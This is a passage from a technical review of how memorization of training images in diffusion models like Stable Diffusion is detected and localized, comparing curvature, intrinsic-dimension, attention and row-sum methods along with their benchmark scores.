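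The identity holds only on average. At the top of a peak, for example, the score is zero however sharp the peak is. A single latent can still give a good estimate because it has so many entries. If all 16,384 directions were independent and had equal variance, the score's squared length would typically differ from its average by only about 1%. Jeon and colleagues found that the two sides of the identity matched well in Stable Diffusion, even late in the run.

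They then apply the same reasoning to the magnitude metric of Wen and colleagues, the length of the text-conditional noise prediction. Suppose that the noisy latents are Gaussian both with and without the prompt, and that their narrow and broad directions line up. Write $k_i$ for the curvature in direction $i$ without the prompt, $k_{i,p}$ for the curvature with it, and $\delta_i$ for the distance between the two means. The expected squared length of the difference between the scores is

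$$\sum_i \left[\,k_i^2\,\delta_i^2 + \frac{(k_i - k_{i,p})^2}{k_{i,p}}\,\right]$$

Jeon and colleagues set the means equal, which removes the first term, and conclude that the metric measures how much the prompt sharpens the density.

However, the omitted term can be the larger one. Suppose training latents have variance 1 in some direction, and the prompt reduces this to 0.0001 around a memorized value one standard deviation from the mean. With the shrinking factor restored, the two terms are as follows.

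| Stage of the run | Shift of the mean | Change in curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.005$ | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| Late step, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 97 |

In this example, the metric measures sharpness late in the run. At the first step, it mostly measures how far the prompt moves the expected image, because the shift of the mean contributes 200 times as much as the change in curvature. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' account that the first prediction is already near the training latent with a memorized prompt, but near the average without a prompt. Real latents are not Gaussian, but anyone who explains the metric by sharpness still has to justify ignoring the shift at the first step, where detection is most useful.

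### A refined measure for the first step

Jeon and colleagues propose a measure that is more sensitive to curvature at the first step. Let $s^\Delta$ be the score with the prompt minus the score without it, and $H^\Delta$ the same difference between the Hessians. The measure is

$$\big\|H^\Delta(x_T)\,s^\Delta(x_T)\big\|^2$$

This measure shows how fast $s^\Delta$ changes when the latent moves along $s^\Delta$. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, with equal means, its average is $\sum_i (k_i-k_{i,p})^4/k_{i,p}$. A direction with ten times the curvature gap therefore counts roughly 10,000 times as much, instead of 100 times. The program computes only the product of the Hessian and $s^\Delta$, so it never builds the full Hessian.

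They tested it on 500 memorized and 500 ordinary prompts for v1.4, and on 219 memorized prompts and the same ordinary ones for v2.0.

| Measure | Steps | Images per prompt | v1.4: AUC | v1.4: TPR at 1% FPR | v2.0: AUC | v2.0: TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude metric | 1 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Magnitude metric | 1 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.944 | 0.980 | 0.876 |
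| Magnitude metric | 50 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.945 |
| Refined measure | 1 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.959 | 0.740 |
| Refined measure | 1 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.895 |

With four images per prompt on v1.4, the refined measure detected 491 of the 500 memorized prompts, compared with 472 for the magnitude metric. With one image, it detected only six more than the magnitude metric, and on v2.0 the gain was about four prompts at most. Curvature seems to add some information at the first step, but the magnitude metric already captures most of it.

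### Starting from flatter noise

If sharpness at the start helps produce a copy, choosing a starting latent in a flatter region should prevent it. Jeon and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the starting noise, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. They minimized an approximation of their sharpness measure plus a penalty on the latent's length, which was meant to keep the latent probable under the Gaussian from which samplers normally draw. They tested 454 memorized prompts for v1.4 and 202 for v2.0. Their plots show that, at a given CLIP score, the resulting images were less similar to the training images than those from the earlier methods they compared, which change the prompt or the attention.

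Like the similar experiments by Han and colleagues, this supports a role for the starting noise. It is weaker evidence for sharpness, because shrinking $s^\Delta$ by a constant factor also lowers the measure. Jeon and colleagues report that minimizing the magnitude metric directly did not converge, which would suggest that curvature matters. But the same approach worked for Han and colleagues, so the failure may be due to the settings.

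Their explanation for why the choice of noise has a lasting effect is also incomplete. They infer that a run starting in a sharp region stays in sharp regions because a deterministic sampler maps each starting latent to exactly one image. A one-to-one map doesn't guarantee this, since it could also carry a flat region into a sharp one.

### Counting the directions in which an image can vary

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes the same peaks in terms of dimension. They assume that a model's images lie on a manifold, a surface that may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The *local intrinsic dimension* of an image is the number of independent directions in which the image can change while staying on that surface. An image that the model can only copy exactly is an isolated point, with dimension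 0. A template copy, such as Webster's carpet example, has a small positive dimension because the carpet's colour can change but the room around it can't.

One way to estimate this number, called FLIPD, uses the score and the trace of the Hessian. For a latent with $D$ entries and a small noise level $\sigma$, again without the shrinking factor, it is

$$\text{FLIPD}(x) = D + \sigma^2\Big(\text{tr}\,H(x) + \|s(x)\|^2\Big)$$

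At the centre of a Gaussian, where the score is zero, a direction of variance $v$ contributes $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ to the dimension. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the direction of variance 1 from the earlier example contributes 0.99 and the direction of variance 0.0001 contributes 0.01, for a total of 1. FLIPD thus counts the directions whose variance is large compared with the noise. It takes the image without added noise as input. The two terms in brackets would cancel if they were averaged over noisy images, by the identity that Jeon and colleagues use.

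Another estimator makes many slightly noisy copies of the image and computes the score at each one. At low noise, the scores point straight back to the surface, so counting the independent directions among them gives the number of directions in which the image cannot vary. This takes four network evaluations per entry of the image, or about 65,000 for one Stable Diffusion latent, so Ross and colleagues use it only on small images.

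Both the curvature and the dimension depend on the Hessian, but making one narrow direction ten times narrower can raise the total curvature a lot while leaving the dimension unchanged. The dimension is also well defined only at low noise, whereas the curvature can be measured throughout a run.

### Overfitting or the data themselves

A low dimension may come from the distribution behind the training data rather than from an error in the model, so Ross and colleagues compare the dimension in the model with that in the data distribution.

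- In *overfitting-driven memorization*, the model's dimension is lower than the true one. The model has failed to learn variation that really exists.
- In *data-driven memorization*, the true dimension is already low, and the model reproduces it correctly. A prompt that names one particular artwork leaves little freedom even for a perfect model.

They illustrate both with a two-dimensional model trained on 100 points, some drawn from a circle and the rest from a single point at its centre. By chance, one training point lay alone on its part of the circle. The model produced near-copies of this point, and its estimated dimension there was about 0. This was overfitting, because a circle has dimension 1. The model also copied the centre point, but the true dimension there was 0.

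For a more realistic test, they generated 50,000 images with each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model and an older kind of model called a generative adversarial network. They found candidate copies with two similarity measures and labelled them by hand. Copies generally had lower estimated dimensions than other images. They then estimated the true dimension from how the nearest training images vary. It was much lower for the sources of exact copies, which suggests that the data led to the copying. The sources of partial copies had ordinary dimensions, but the adversarial network's partial copies had low ones, which suggests overfitting. Estimating the true dimension this way gives low values for images with many near-duplicates, so the result for exact copies may largely be another sign of duplication.

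On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Ross and colleagues compared 86 training images that the model copies verbatim with about 4,250 others. FLIPD's dimension estimates were lower for the copied images, both with and without their captions. The magnitude metric appeared to separate the groups best, but FLIPD can also be used when only the image is available. Nobody can estimate the true dimension at this scale, so the test can't show which kind of memorization was involved.

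In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues adjusted a prompt's embedding to raise the estimated dimension. The images became somewhat less like the training images but often had chaotic textures, so a higher dimension is not enough to make a good new image.

Whether memorization counts as data-driven or as overfitting depends on whether the true distribution, which a model should learn, is the dataset as scraped, including duplicates, or the wider population of images it was drawn from. Ross and colleagues prove that if a distribution can produce exact duplicates of an image, that image has dimension 0. By their definition, copying a heavily duplicated LAION image is therefore data-driven, and a perfect model of LAION would do it too. Kim and Lee see the repetition as a sampling bias and exclude duplicates from the data's intrinsic structure, so they would call the same copy overfitting.

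### When sampling settles on one training image

The ideal denoiser predicts a weighted average of all training images, and as the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to one of them. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) call this transition collapse and use statistical physics to work out when it happens.

Consider $N$ training images drawn from a Gaussian with variance $v_i$ in direction $i$. Take one of them and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$. When there are many directions, the ideal denoiser puts nearly all its weight on that image roughly when

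$$\log N < \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\!\left(1+\frac{v_i}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The left side is the information needed to pick one image out of $N$, and the right side is the information the noisy image still contains about the original. Once that is enough to identify the original, the average collapses onto it.

With 100 directions of variance 1, collapse begins at a noise variance of about 6.8 for 1,000 images and about 3.1 for a million. Delaying it until the noise variance falls to 0.1 would take around $10^{52}$ images. More data delays collapse, but the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of directions.

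The same calculation suggests why the denoiser settles on duplicated images at higher noise. If one image appears $m$ times, its weight is multiplied by $m$, and the left side becomes $\log(N/m)$. In the example with a million images, 100 copies of one image raise the noise variance at which the denoiser settles on it from about 3.1 to 4.9. A prompt can have a similar effect. If only one training image matches it, there are no other candidates to rule out, and the prediction can settle on that image at the first step.

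Collapse can affect some directions before others. In the sum above, a direction with 100 times the variance of the noise contributes 2.3, while one with a hundredth of the noise's variance contributes 0.005. So the directions with the most variation contribute most to telling training images apart. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Losing Dimensions*, extended the theory to data on manifolds and found that a model can lose different directions at different noise levels and dataset sizes. Under some conditions, it loses the directions with the most variation first. The most prominent features of an image could then become fixed while its finer details still vary.

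That would be a partial copy, but not necessarily the kind seen in Stable Diffusion. Near-duplicate training images are a simpler explanation for Webster's templates. The theory also describes an ideal or nearly ideal denoiser, and the networks that Dodson and colleagues trained collapsed much less often.

### Simple images are sharp too

The main objection to all these measures is that a narrow peak can have causes other than memorization. If a prompt asks for a black background, the background should be black in every image. The density is then very narrow in the directions that would change the background, although the model has copied nothing.

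Ross and colleagues saw this problem on CIFAR-10, where some of the images with the lowest estimated dimensions were simple but not copies. Dividing each image's estimated dimension by its PNG file size, a rough measure of complexity, separated copies from other images slightly better. Simplicity does not seem to explain their result in Stable Diffusion, because drawings of monsters from the game Tuxemon compressed better than the memorized images but had higher estimated dimensions.

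Kim and Lee show how serious the problem can be for a detector. To detect memorized prompts, they measured curvature at the last sampling step with the prompt, averaged over the latent and over four seeds. They then subtracted a baseline, either the curvature without the prompt or the curvature in an earlier version of the model (v1.1 for v1.4, v2.0 for v2.1). They also tried the squared difference between the scores instead of the curvature difference.

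| Score | v1.4: AUC | v1.4: TPR at 1% FPR | v2.1: AUC | v2.1: TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature with the prompt | 0.861 | 0.082 | 0.775 | 0.000 |
| Minus curvature without the prompt | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| Minus curvature in the earlier version | 0.989 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.963 |
| Squared score difference, with and without the prompt | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
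| Squared score difference from the earlier version | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.968 |

At a 1% false positive rate on v1.4, curvature alone detected 41 of the 500 memorized prompts, and subtracting the curvature measured without a prompt raised this to 491. Sharpness alone is therefore a poor sign of memorization in these models, and a better sign is how much sharper the density is than expected. Kim and Lee also apply the subtraction separately to each part of the latent to map copied regions.

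Their explanation is that both versions of the density share the sharpness that comes from simple content, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The results with earlier versions of the model support this because both models receive the same prompt, so the difference between them can't simply measure whether the network has processed the text.

The squared score difference works so well because of another identity, which needs no Gaussian assumption. Fix a noisy latent $x$ and average over the captions $c$ that could belong to it:

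$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\|s(x,c)-s(x)\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{tr}\,H(x)-\text{tr}\,H(x,c)\big]$$

The right side is the average increase in total curvature due to the caption. Kim and Lee argue that late in the run, the increase for the actual prompt can replace this average, because the latent is already enough to identify the caption that produced it.

That argument implies that, in an ideal model, the subtraction would remove the signal along with the background. By Bayes' rule, the log density with a caption differs from the log density without one only by $\log p(c \mid x)$ and a constant. If the latent makes the caption certain, $\log p(c \mid x)$ is flat and both differences are zero, so an ideal model would be just as sharp around the memorized image without the prompt. The method works because Stable Diffusion without a prompt is not that sharp, which fits Kim and Lee's description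 of the promptless model as underfitted. The signal could therefore weaken in a model that learned its training images better without captions.

The table also bears on Asthana and Belagiannis's claim that norms such as the magnitude metric work poorly at low noise. They found that the metric separated memorized from ordinary prompts less well at a low-noise step, but they had given the network pure noise labeled as low noise, a combination that never occurs in normal sampling. On properly denoised latents, Kim and Lee's squared score difference, which is the magnitude metric squared, worked very well at the last step. Asthana and Belagiannis's alignment measure may still be useful. They found that the text-conditional and promptless scores pointed in more similar directions for memorized prompts at the low-noise setting, and they combined this alignment with the magnitude at high noise in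 a detector that needs no denoising steps.

Subtracting an earlier version works on v2.1 even though v2.0 already copies some training images. To find out why, Kim and Lee trained a small model on 10,000 points, with 99.5% along a slightly noisy line and 0.5% in a tiny cluster away from it. The curvature on the line soon levelled off at the value expected from the data. The model was already generating points from the cluster after 20,000 updates, but the curvature there kept rising until training ended at 60,000. A model can therefore keep sharpening a peak long after it starts producing copies.

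The continued sharpening that Kim and Lee call overfitting moved the model toward the correct curvature, because the cluster is in the training distribution and its true width is close to zero. By Ross and colleagues' definition, this would be data-driven memorization that the model learned slowly because the examples were rare. Subtracting a baseline can show that a model learned a peak late, or that the peak depends on the prompt, but it can't distinguish overfitting from an accurate fit to duplicated data.

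## Partial copies, and finding the copied region

Total curvature, intrinsic dimension and the magnitude metric each give one number for a whole image. A template copy reproduces only part of a training image, so that number combines the copied part with content the model made up and doesn't show where the copied part is. Several groups have therefore tried to map the copied region.

*TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows a typical case from Stable Diffusion v1.4, in which the copied content stays in place across six seeds while the colour of the walls changes. One of the paper's test prompts is "Foyer painted in HABANERO", which sounds like a line from a paint catalogue, so this template may have arisen in the same way as Webster's carpet pictures.

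### Why partial copies are harder to detect

The magnitude metric is the length of the text-conditional noise prediction over the whole latent. Suppose this prediction is $r$ times its ordinary size inside the copied region and ordinary elsewhere, and the region covers a share $f$ of the latent. Compared with an ordinary image, the metric then rises by a factor of

$$\sqrt{f r^2 + 1 - f}$$

With $r = 3$, a full copy triples the metric, a copy covering 56% of the image multiplies it by 2.3, and one covering 4% raises it by only 15%. The metric should therefore still detect a large template but could easily miss a small logo or watermark.

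Chen, Liu and colleagues measured this on v1.4 in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024). They generated 16 images from each of 300 memorized prompts and labelled every image by hand as a full copy, a partial copy or neither. Partial copies had lower values than full copies, and their values overlapped more with those of ordinary images, so pooling all copies mixes two different distributions. After one denoising step, the metric detected 93.4% of full copies but only 62.9% of partial copies at a 1% false positive rate.

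In the NeMo experiments, template prompts also involved more neurons than verbatim ones, and the images they produced had a median SSCD score of 0.04 against the training image. The score is low partly because the images differ outside the copied part. Chen and colleagues show outputs that reproduce the same template but fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold.

That probably doesn't fully explain a score as low as 0.04. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,500 images generated from the same 300 prompts. They compared each image with all 498 memorized training images they could retrieve and kept the best match. SSCD then detected 99.3% of template copies at a 1% false positive rate, although the fixed threshold of 0.5 classified only 66% of template and ordinary images correctly. So SSCD is good at ranking template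 copies above ordinary images if the right training image is among the candidates. The NeMo experiments may often have compared an output with the image paired with its caption when the model had copied a related image. They also used all 500 of Webster's prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues left out 200 because not all of them lead to copying.

### Attention to the end token at the last step

The first method for mapping the copied region uses cross-attention. At the last denoising step of an ordinary image, the end token receives very little attention, mostly at fine edges or scattered points. In a copy, it receives much more, and the attention falls on the copied region. Chen and colleagues call this a *bright ending*.

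They average the end token's attention maps from the first two cross-attention layers in the down blocks, which work at the latent's full resolution of 64×64. In a test of 9,600 images, half from memorized prompts, attention was close to zero for ordinary images, higher for partial copies and highest for full copies. Their explanation is that the model normally stops using the prompt's overall meaning once only fine details remain, but keeps relying on it when it has overfitted to a caption.

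When Kim and No zeroed the end token's embedding on v1.4, the copying continued, so the bright area probably shows where the copy is but doesn't cause it.

Chen and colleagues used the map $m$ as a set of weights for the magnitude metric, with $\bar m$ for its mean and $\circ$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$d_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big\|\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big)\circ m\big\|_2}{\bar m}$$

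The table shows the true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Steps averaged | Partial copies, unweighted | Partial copies, weighted | Full copies, unweighted | Full copies, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.629 | 0.731 | 0.934 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.560 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The weights helped with partial copies and made almost no difference for full ones, as expected if the map finds the right area. But dividing by the map's mean raises the score for any uneven map. If the noise prediction were equally large everywhere, a map of ones over 56% of the image and zeros elsewhere would still raise the score by a third. Chen and colleagues report that ordinary images' scores hardly changed, so this effect may be small in practice. Repeating the test with shuffled maps would measure it.

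The map also requires a complete run, so the one-step score cannot serve as an early warning. The map added little to comparisons between outputs and training images. For partial copies, combining SSCD with pixel distance raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed copies and false alarms, from 0.940 to 0.991. Weighting the pixel distance by the map then raised it only slightly, to 0.995.

### Variance at individual locations

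Kim and Lee look for places where the model leaves no room for variation. Counting the directions in which an image can vary (its intrinsic dimension) isn't enough, and they show why with two 64×64 images that can each vary in 64 ways. In the first, the variation is spread across the picture, as with changes in pose or lighting. In the second, it is confined to one 8×8 patch, and the other 4,032 pixels are fixed. Both images have the same intrinsic dimension, but only the second looks like a template copy.

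They therefore measure curvature separately at each entry of the latent, using the diagonal of the Hessian, and subtract the same baselines as in their detector. For a prompt $c$ and the promptless baseline, this gives

$$\Delta h = \text{diag}\big({-H(x,c)}\big) - \text{diag}\big({-H(x)}\big)$$

Adding up the latent's channels at each location produces the map.

Computing the whole Hessian would take too long, so Kim and Lee estimate its diagonal with random vectors. If $z$ is a list of random signs, +1 or −1, then for any matrix $A$

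$$\text{diag}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[z\odot (Az)\big]$$

where $\odot$ is again multiplication entry by entry. Each entry of $Az$ mixes a whole row of $A$, but multiplying by $z$ again makes every off-diagonal term average to zero. Sixteen such vectors add about 0.4 seconds to a generation that takes 1.1.

The squared score difference at each location needs no second derivatives but gives a noisier map. With the earlier release as the baseline, nearly 90% of ordinary images had at least one stray pixel above the threshold that worked best for templates. Averaging over small neighbourhoods removed most of these errors.

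The method finds regions that the prompt fixes in place. It does not work well for a memorized celebrity or artistic style, which can appear in many different arrangements.

### Telling a copied region from a plain one without a baseline

A baseline isn't always available, because some models take no prompt and developers often don't release earlier versions. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) needs no baseline because it uses more of the Hessian than its diagonal.

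They treat the denoiser as a filter. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the clean prediction, rescaled to match the noisy latent, changes when the noisy latent changes. For an ideal denoiser,

$$J = I + \sigma^2 H$$

Each row of $J$ shows how much one output entry depends on each input entry. On a plain wall of $N$ pixels, a good denoiser estimates each pixel by averaging all $N$ noisy ones, so every entry in the row is $1/N$. In a memorized region, the denoiser outputs the memorized pixels regardless of the input, so every entry is 0. When $N$ is large, $1/N$ is also close to 0, so the diagonal of $J$ is nearly the same in both cases. The row sum distinguishes them because it is 1 for the wall and 0 for the copy.

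Slightly brightening the whole noisy latent also shows this. The wall in the clean prediction gets brighter, but a memorized region stays the same.

Mahajan and colleagues work out a simple case in which all $N$ pixels share one unknown brightness with variance $\tau^2$. When the latent is $\alpha$ times the clean image plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the row sum is

$$g = \frac{N\alpha^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + N\alpha^2\tau^2}$$

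and each diagonal entry is $g/N$. The table applies the formula to 100 pixels, comparing a wall that could have any brightness ($\tau^2 = 1$) with one whose brightness is nearly fixed ($\tau^2 = 0.0001$).

| Noise relative to image, $\sigma/\alpha$ | Row sum, free wall | Row sum, fixed wall | Diagonal, free wall | Diagonal, fixed wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
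| 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The row sum differs most between the free wall and the fixed wall at intermediate noise levels. At very high noise, it is low for both, because the latent contains little information about the image. At very low noise, it is high for both, because the latent is more precise than the model's memory.

To compute the map, their program runs the network once with a small constant added to one channel of the latent and once with the same constant subtracted, then compares the two outputs. Repeating this for all four channels of Stable Diffusion's latent takes eight network evaluations and no random vectors. The score at each location is the amount by which the row sums fall short of 1, added over the channels.

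Real networks only roughly follow the prediction. Mahajan and colleagues computed full matrices for 37 images from v1.4 after 15 of 50 steps. The median row sum was 0.88 in ordinary images and 0.89 outside copied templates. It was 0.41 inside templates, 0.54 in matching copies and 0.58 in retrieved copies. The model therefore still responds to the latent in copied regions, but much less than it does elsewhere.

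They also trained a model without prompts on 70,000 photographs of faces, with the same watermark pasted into 10% of them at random positions. The median row sum was 0.48 inside generated watermarks and 0.97 in ordinary images. A region can therefore become fixed without any prompt, and the bright-ending map, by design, cannot detect such cases.

### Combining curvature from the last two steps

Gu and colleagues return to the curvature with the prompt minus the curvature without it. They set negative values to zero, strengthen the peaks and smooth the map without blurring across edges in the latent. Their method, TACO, then combines the maps from the last two steps, giving the earlier one twice the weight.

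They argue that real copying produces a response that persists across steps, while noise in the map does not. In 200 samples, the strongest curvature rose sharply toward the end of the run for memorized images and stayed in much the same places over the last two steps. But the latent barely changes between those steps, so almost any stable feature of the image would also stay in place.

Combining the steps adds little accuracy. On v1.4 templates, the full method scores 0.942 on the overlap measure described below, and the last step alone scores 0.936. Kim and Lee's method scores 0.907 in Gu and colleagues' own run, so most of the improvement over it must come from the other changes. On a mixed set of images from v2.1, the last step alone scores slightly higher than both steps together, 0.926 compared with 0.923.

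### Accuracy on the same masks

Kim and Lee tested the maps against Webster's masks, which mark the parts that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. They used only outputs that closely match a training image inside its mask. For full copies, the correct mask covers the whole image, and for ordinary images it is empty.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area both masks cover by the area at least one of them covers. The baseline for judging scores is a program that marks every pixel. It scores 0.560 on v1.4 templates and 0.649 on v2.1 templates, because the average template covers 56% and 65% of the picture, respectively.

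The mixed sets in the table also contain ordinary images and, for v1.4, full copies. On an ordinary image, an empty mask scores 1 and any other mask scores 0.

| Map | Figures from | v1.4 templates | v1.4 mixed | v2.1 templates | v2.1 mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pixel marked | Kim and Lee | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.325 |
| No pixel marked | Kim and Lee | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
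| Bright ending | Kim and Lee | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| Curvature with the prompt | Kim and Lee | 0.586 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.500 |
| Minus curvature without the prompt | Kim and Lee | 0.899 | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.866 |
| Minus curvature in the earlier version | Kim and Lee | 0.921 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| Row sums | Mahajan and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.571 |
| Row sums after a check of the whole image | Mahajan and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
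| TACO | Gu and colleagues | 0.942 | – | 0.957 | – |

Curvature with no baseline is barely more accurate than marking the whole image as copied, and on v2.1 templates it is no more accurate. Subtracting either baseline makes it accurate, and so does replacing the diagonal with row sums.

The figures come from slightly different selections of images. I left out TACO's results on its mixed set because that set has a different composition, and marking every pixel of its v1.4 images scores only 0.386. On templates, the three papers report similar scores for curvature minus the promptless baseline, from 0.899 to 0.907 on v1.4. Their scores for bright endings differ more, with Gu and colleagues reporting 0.794 on v2.1 templates instead of 0.933.

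Bright endings work best on v2.1, where about 85% of the memorized prompts begin with "Shaw Floors". Kim and Lee point out that the part that varies in these pictures is usually a plain floor. Others had already found that the end token tends to attend to the foreground, so its attention map may be right partly because the copied part is busier. When the rest of the picture has complex textures, the map often marks that as well.

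Row sums have the highest scores on templates but are less reliable on ordinary images, because plain studio backgrounds are also fairly predictable in the middle of a run. Mahajan and colleagues therefore first use the map after five steps to decide whether the image contains any copying, and return an empty mask if it doesn't. This check raises the score on the mixed v1.4 set from 0.637 to 0.940. On Realistic Vision, however, it wrongly rejected 26.5% of full copies, and the mixed score was 0.849, compared with 0.951 for Kim and Lee's promptless baseline.

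Part of the advantage comes from tuning. Mahajan and colleagues chose their steps and the check's threshold on a fifth of the images, using the correct masks, whereas Kim and Lee's method always uses the last step. When Mahajan and colleagues tuned every method this way, their own was still best in eight of ten settings, but by smaller margins. On the watermarked faces, the method that subtracts an earlier version scored 0.790 after tuning, up from 0.439, while row sums alone scored 0.836.

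All these scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Kim and Lee, and later Mahajan and colleagues, convert each map into a mask using whichever threshold gives the best average score on the images they are evaluating. A user would have to choose the threshold in advance.

### When in the run each map works

The row-sum map works best on Stable Diffusion after about 15 of 50 steps, when $\sigma/\alpha$ is close to 3. At the last step, it scores 0.563 on v1.4 templates, the same as marking every pixel. This is expected from the formula for the fixed wall.

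Kim and Lee's maps mostly improve in the later steps. The table shows the maps' scores on v1.4 templates by step, with v1.1 as the earlier version.

| Map | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 40 | Step 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature minus promptless curvature | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.747 | 0.920 |
| Curvature minus curvature in v1.1 | 0.688 | 0.843 | 0.879 | 0.914 | 0.936 |
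| Squared score difference from promptless | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.814 | 0.837 |
| Squared score difference from v1.1 | 0.836 | 0.860 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.874 |

(The last value in the first row is 0.899 in their main comparison, for what seems to be the same setting, so differences of two points should not decide which method is better.)

With the promptless baseline, the curvature map is no better than marking everything until after step 30. Kim and Lee attribute this to noise, which limits how high the curvature can go, so both the model and the baseline reach the limit early in the run. This can't be the whole explanation, because the limit also applies when the baseline is v1.1, and that curvature map already scores 0.843 at step 20. The squared score difference from v1.1 works even at step 10. The model's predictions therefore contain information about the copied region long before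 the image is finished, which agrees with the row-sum results. On v2.1, with v2.0 as the baseline, neither map works well before step 30.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether their map helps prevent copies. They applied Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment only within the mapped region. Compared with applying it everywhere, this reduced copies from 20.5% of images to 9.0%, and reduced a standard measure of visible change outside the region from 0.708 to 0.158. The map therefore seems to identify an area that can be changed without much effect on the rest of the image.

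### Foregrounds that survive pruning

Di and colleagues asked whether removing neurons or weights also removes partial copies. Their program separates the foreground from the background in both the generated and the training image, then compares the images using multi-scale SSIM. If the whole images are similar enough, it counts the generated image as a verbatim copy. Otherwise it compares the foregrounds and then the backgrounds.

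They generated five images from each of Webster's 500 prompts on v1.4, before and after several interventions: NeMo, the Wanda-based pruning and the methods of Wen and colleagues. Most interventions removed over 90% of the verbatim copies and most background copies, but many foreground copies remained. NeMo's original results for template prompts had not settled whether partial copies would remain.

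Some of the remaining foreground copies may be former verbatim copies that lost only their backgrounds. In that case, the intervention weakened them but left the most recognizable part. The average counts do not show how often this happened.

The measure may also be biased toward finding copied foregrounds. As written, the algorithm blanks out everything outside the foreground before comparing the two pictures. If two unrelated objects each fill a tenth of the frame, most of both pictures is blank and matches perfectly. Stable Diffusion 3 showed little memorization by this measure on the same prompts, so this bias probably does not explain all the remaining copies. Comparing only the pixels inside the foregrounds would be a better test.

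The other main finding is that many prompts matched several different training images over five generations. With 20 generations, one prompt matched 17. The abstract describes individual generations as linked to clusters of training images, but the program matches each output only to its closest training image. The results are therefore evidence that one prompt can lead to many training images, not that one output combines them. The variety of matches may also partly reflect near-duplicates, since a generated room with a new carpet could match any of several catalogue pictures of the same room.

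Di and colleagues then grouped the prompts into 12 clusters by meaning and switched off all the neurons that NeMo had found for any prompt in a cluster. This reduced copying somewhat more than switching off each prompt's own neurons. The average score rose from 0.74 to 0.83 on their scale, which gives up to 2 points when a copy disappears and subtracts points when one appears. One measure of image quality fell from 3.63 to 3.52, and most of the links to several training images remained. The small gain may come from related prompts sharing some neurons, or just from switching off more neurons.

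### Memorization as a matter of degree

These results make it hard to classify a prompt as memorized or not. The same prompt can give a full copy from one seed, a partial copy from another and a new image from a third, so Chen and colleagues label images instead of prompts. Even the established categories depend on the output. Webster's scheme classes one generated image as a matching copy because its caption belongs to a single training image, but it reproduces only part of that training image.

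The size of the copied area is not a good measure of its importance either. A watermark covering 4% of a picture may matter more to its owner than a plain background covering half of it. Di and colleagues separate foregrounds from backgrounds partly for this reason, but the distinction is crude. In the carpet-shop pictures, the copied part is the furnished room, and a segmentation program might treat much of that room as background.

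A more useful description would give the region, the training image it matches, and how often the match occurs across seeds. The maps give only the region, by showing where the model has little freedom. Someone still has to compare that region with the training data to establish that it is a copy.

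## How reliable the internal detectors are

Testing a detector requires knowing which prompts produce copies of training images. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, most groups have relied on a list of 500 prompts published by Webster, on which the better detectors usually reach AUCs above 0.95. Those scores are weaker evidence that the detectors work if many of the prompts don't produce copies.

### The 500 memorized prompts

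Wen and colleagues say the 500 prompts produce outputs that score above 0.7 on SSCD against the memorized image. Kim and colleagues found that only 135 of the 446 prompts whose training images they could obtain produced even one such output across 20 seeds.

Webster's released labels, which Kim and colleagues tabulate, explain much of the difference. He labelled 86 of the 500 prompts as matching copies, 30 as retrieved copies and 229 as templates, and identified no copy for the other 155. The three copy labels total 345, the number of memorized prompts that Hong and colleagues counted in the same set. The released list has exactly 500 prompts, so Wen and colleagues probably used all of it rather than selecting prompts by their scores.

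Test results also depend on the choice of comparison image. Kim and colleagues compared each output only with the training image paired with the prompt, so retrieved copies and templates can fail the test. Even so, at least 49 of the 135 prompts that passed did not have the "matching" label.

Mahajan and colleagues used a looser check on 400 of the prompts, counting a prompt as verified if any of four seeds produced a copy of any kind.

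| Test on v1.4 | Prompts that pass | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Described as scoring above 0.7 | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| Labelled by Webster as any kind of copy | 345 of 500 | 69% |
| Verified copy of any kind in four seeds | 219 of 400 | 55% |
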